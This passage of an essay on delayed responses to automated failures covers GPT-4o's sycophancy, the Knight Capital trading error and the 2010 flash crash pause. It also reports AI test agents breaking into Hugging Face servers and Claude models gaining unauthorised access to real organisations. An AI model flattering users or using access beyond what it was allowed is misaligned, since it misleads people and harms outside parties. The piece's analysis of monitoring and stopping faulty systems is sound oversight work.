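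OpenAI waited less than a month for users' judgement. *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (Constellation Research, 2025), which summarises the company's second account, reports that users soon noticed the exaggerated praise. Their complaints were fast and accurate, perhaps because they were about the model's behaviour in general. Someone can enjoy each compliment and still realise after the tenth that the model praises everything. But users could complain only after the release, when people were already relying on the model's answers.

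OpenAI planned two changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should make the feedback more accurate but also makes learning slower. According to the second account, the company should also test for personality problems before release, as it does for safety risks, which would catch some faults without waiting for users. Those tests would have to cover the finished model, because the flattery came from a combination of changes that each seemed helpful, according to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a digest of the second account. Testing the changes one at a time could have missed it.

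OpenAI stopped the behaviour within four days, partly because it could go back to an earlier version. When it announced the withdrawal, it was still testing lasting fixes and had not yet corrected the training that produced the behaviour.

### Knight Capital: $10 million a minute

Even a system that doesn't learn can act faster than its overseers can respond. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, began sending unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

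Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the last one. An old program on that server was meant to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a change made years earlier had disabled that check. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which it later closed the unwanted positions.

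The first signal came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

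Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one hurried attempt, they misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers began running the faulty old program too, which made the problem worse.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the system without first diagnosing the problem, but the firm had given them no guidance on when to do so. Suppose a needless disconnection would have cost $1 million, and staff saw only a 10% chance that the strange positions came from a serious fault. Such a fault could lose $10.2 million a minute, so each minute of investigation would have had an expected cost of about $1 million, as much as a needless disconnection.

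An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, with a loss of roughly $140,000.

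Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a system still using test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight made changes to prevent that error but did not check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. OpenAI's repair in early July 2026 was similarly narrow.

The trading loss brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC fined Knight more than 14 months later, and the fine equalled what the firm had lost, on average, in about 70 seconds of the trading error.

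### The flash crash: a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, an automatic pause helped to end a sudden fall in the US stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets. Much of the selling was in E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts. According to the regulators, "fundamental" traders, who were not just trading in and out for quick profits, sold about 80,000 contracts overall and bought only about 50,000.

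At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the exchange operator CME paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Afterwards, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover.

CME Group (2010) attributes the pause's effect to the time it gave traders to enter, change or cancel orders. Blocking sales can't have been the main reason it worked. Fundamental selling exceeded fundamental buying by about 30,000 contracts over 13 minutes, or roughly 190 every five seconds. Even if selling was ten times as fast by the end, the pause held back only about 1,900 contracts. Five seconds is long enough for a trading program to recalculate its prices and place new orders. A person could perhaps cancel an order or switch off a program, but could hardly find out why the market was falling.

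The pause resembled the move-and-wait strategy of operators of distant robots. In a fast market, traders may respond to prices that other traders have already changed. A pause for everyone lets them all see the same prices before they act again.

The seller's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. This supports the idea that the pause helped, but a single crash can't show what would have happened without one.

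The safeguard also covered only part of the market. A second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about 2:45, and some shares traded for one cent over the next few minutes. Nasdaq later cancelled the most extreme trades, which undid some of the harm. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Traders would then need time to interpret the news as well as adjust their orders.

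### Stopping before understanding

The four incidents lasted from minutes to months, and the most important part of the delay came at a different point in each.

| Incident | First warning | When it stopped | Harm by then | Delay that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Staff noticed some of the behaviour after about 14 days | Hugging Face ended the break-in; OpenAI began stopping its test on day 68 | Code run on 41 servers, private data and source code copied | 55 days from one team's observation to the company's understanding |
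| GPT-4o | Users complained soon after release | Within 4 days | Flattering and sometimes dangerous answers | Weeks needed to learn what quick ratings missed |
| Knight Capital | Emails 89 minutes before the market opened | After about 45 minutes of trading | Over $460 million | 45 minutes spent on diagnosis and repair |
| Flash crash | Automatic trigger after about 13 minutes of heavy selling | At once, for 5 seconds | Sharp falls in futures and shares | 13 minutes before the trigger |

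At Knight, staff tried to find the fault before they stopped the system. In June, OpenAI's staff let the test run without understanding what the agents' messages meant. In the flash crash, the safeguard stopped trading at once, before anyone knew the cause, and regulators needed nearly five months to publish their explanation.

Stopping first caused little disruption in the flash crash, where the pause lasted five seconds, and with GPT-4o, which OpenAI could replace with an earlier version. Pausing research is more disruptive. If a company paused its tests for four hours after each of 20 severe alerts a month, and 19 were false, it would lose 76 hours of testing a month to false alarms. The pauses could still be worthwhile if the remaining alert concerned a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

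### What the record leaves out

Such incidents can show how a delay causes harm, but not how often it does. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults a year, stops 990 of them within minutes and publishes reports only on the ten it caught weeks later. A reader of those reports might conclude that the company usually takes weeks to respond.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. If a company receives 200 alerts a year like the one on 27 June and only one comes before a break-in, staff who ignore every alert will be right 99.5% of the time. After the break-in, investigators will concentrate on the one alert that mattered. Ignoring all 200 could still be the wrong policy if one break-in does more harm than 200 short pauses. Whether staff should have acted depends on how likely the danger seemed and on how much harm a pause or a missed incident would do.

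The longest delays may be missing from the record because nobody has discovered the incidents. Anthropic found three of its own only because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 prompted it to search the records of its past cybersecurity tests. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In a later assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

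Willison (2026) notes that the earliest of the three incidents took place in April, so it is probably the one mentioned above that went undetected for roughly three months. No one looked for the problem until nearly all of that time had passed.

A small random check would probably have missed all three incidents. They involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those six, reviewers would have had to examine about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. At Anthropic's usual 50 human reviews a week, that would take about 21 years.
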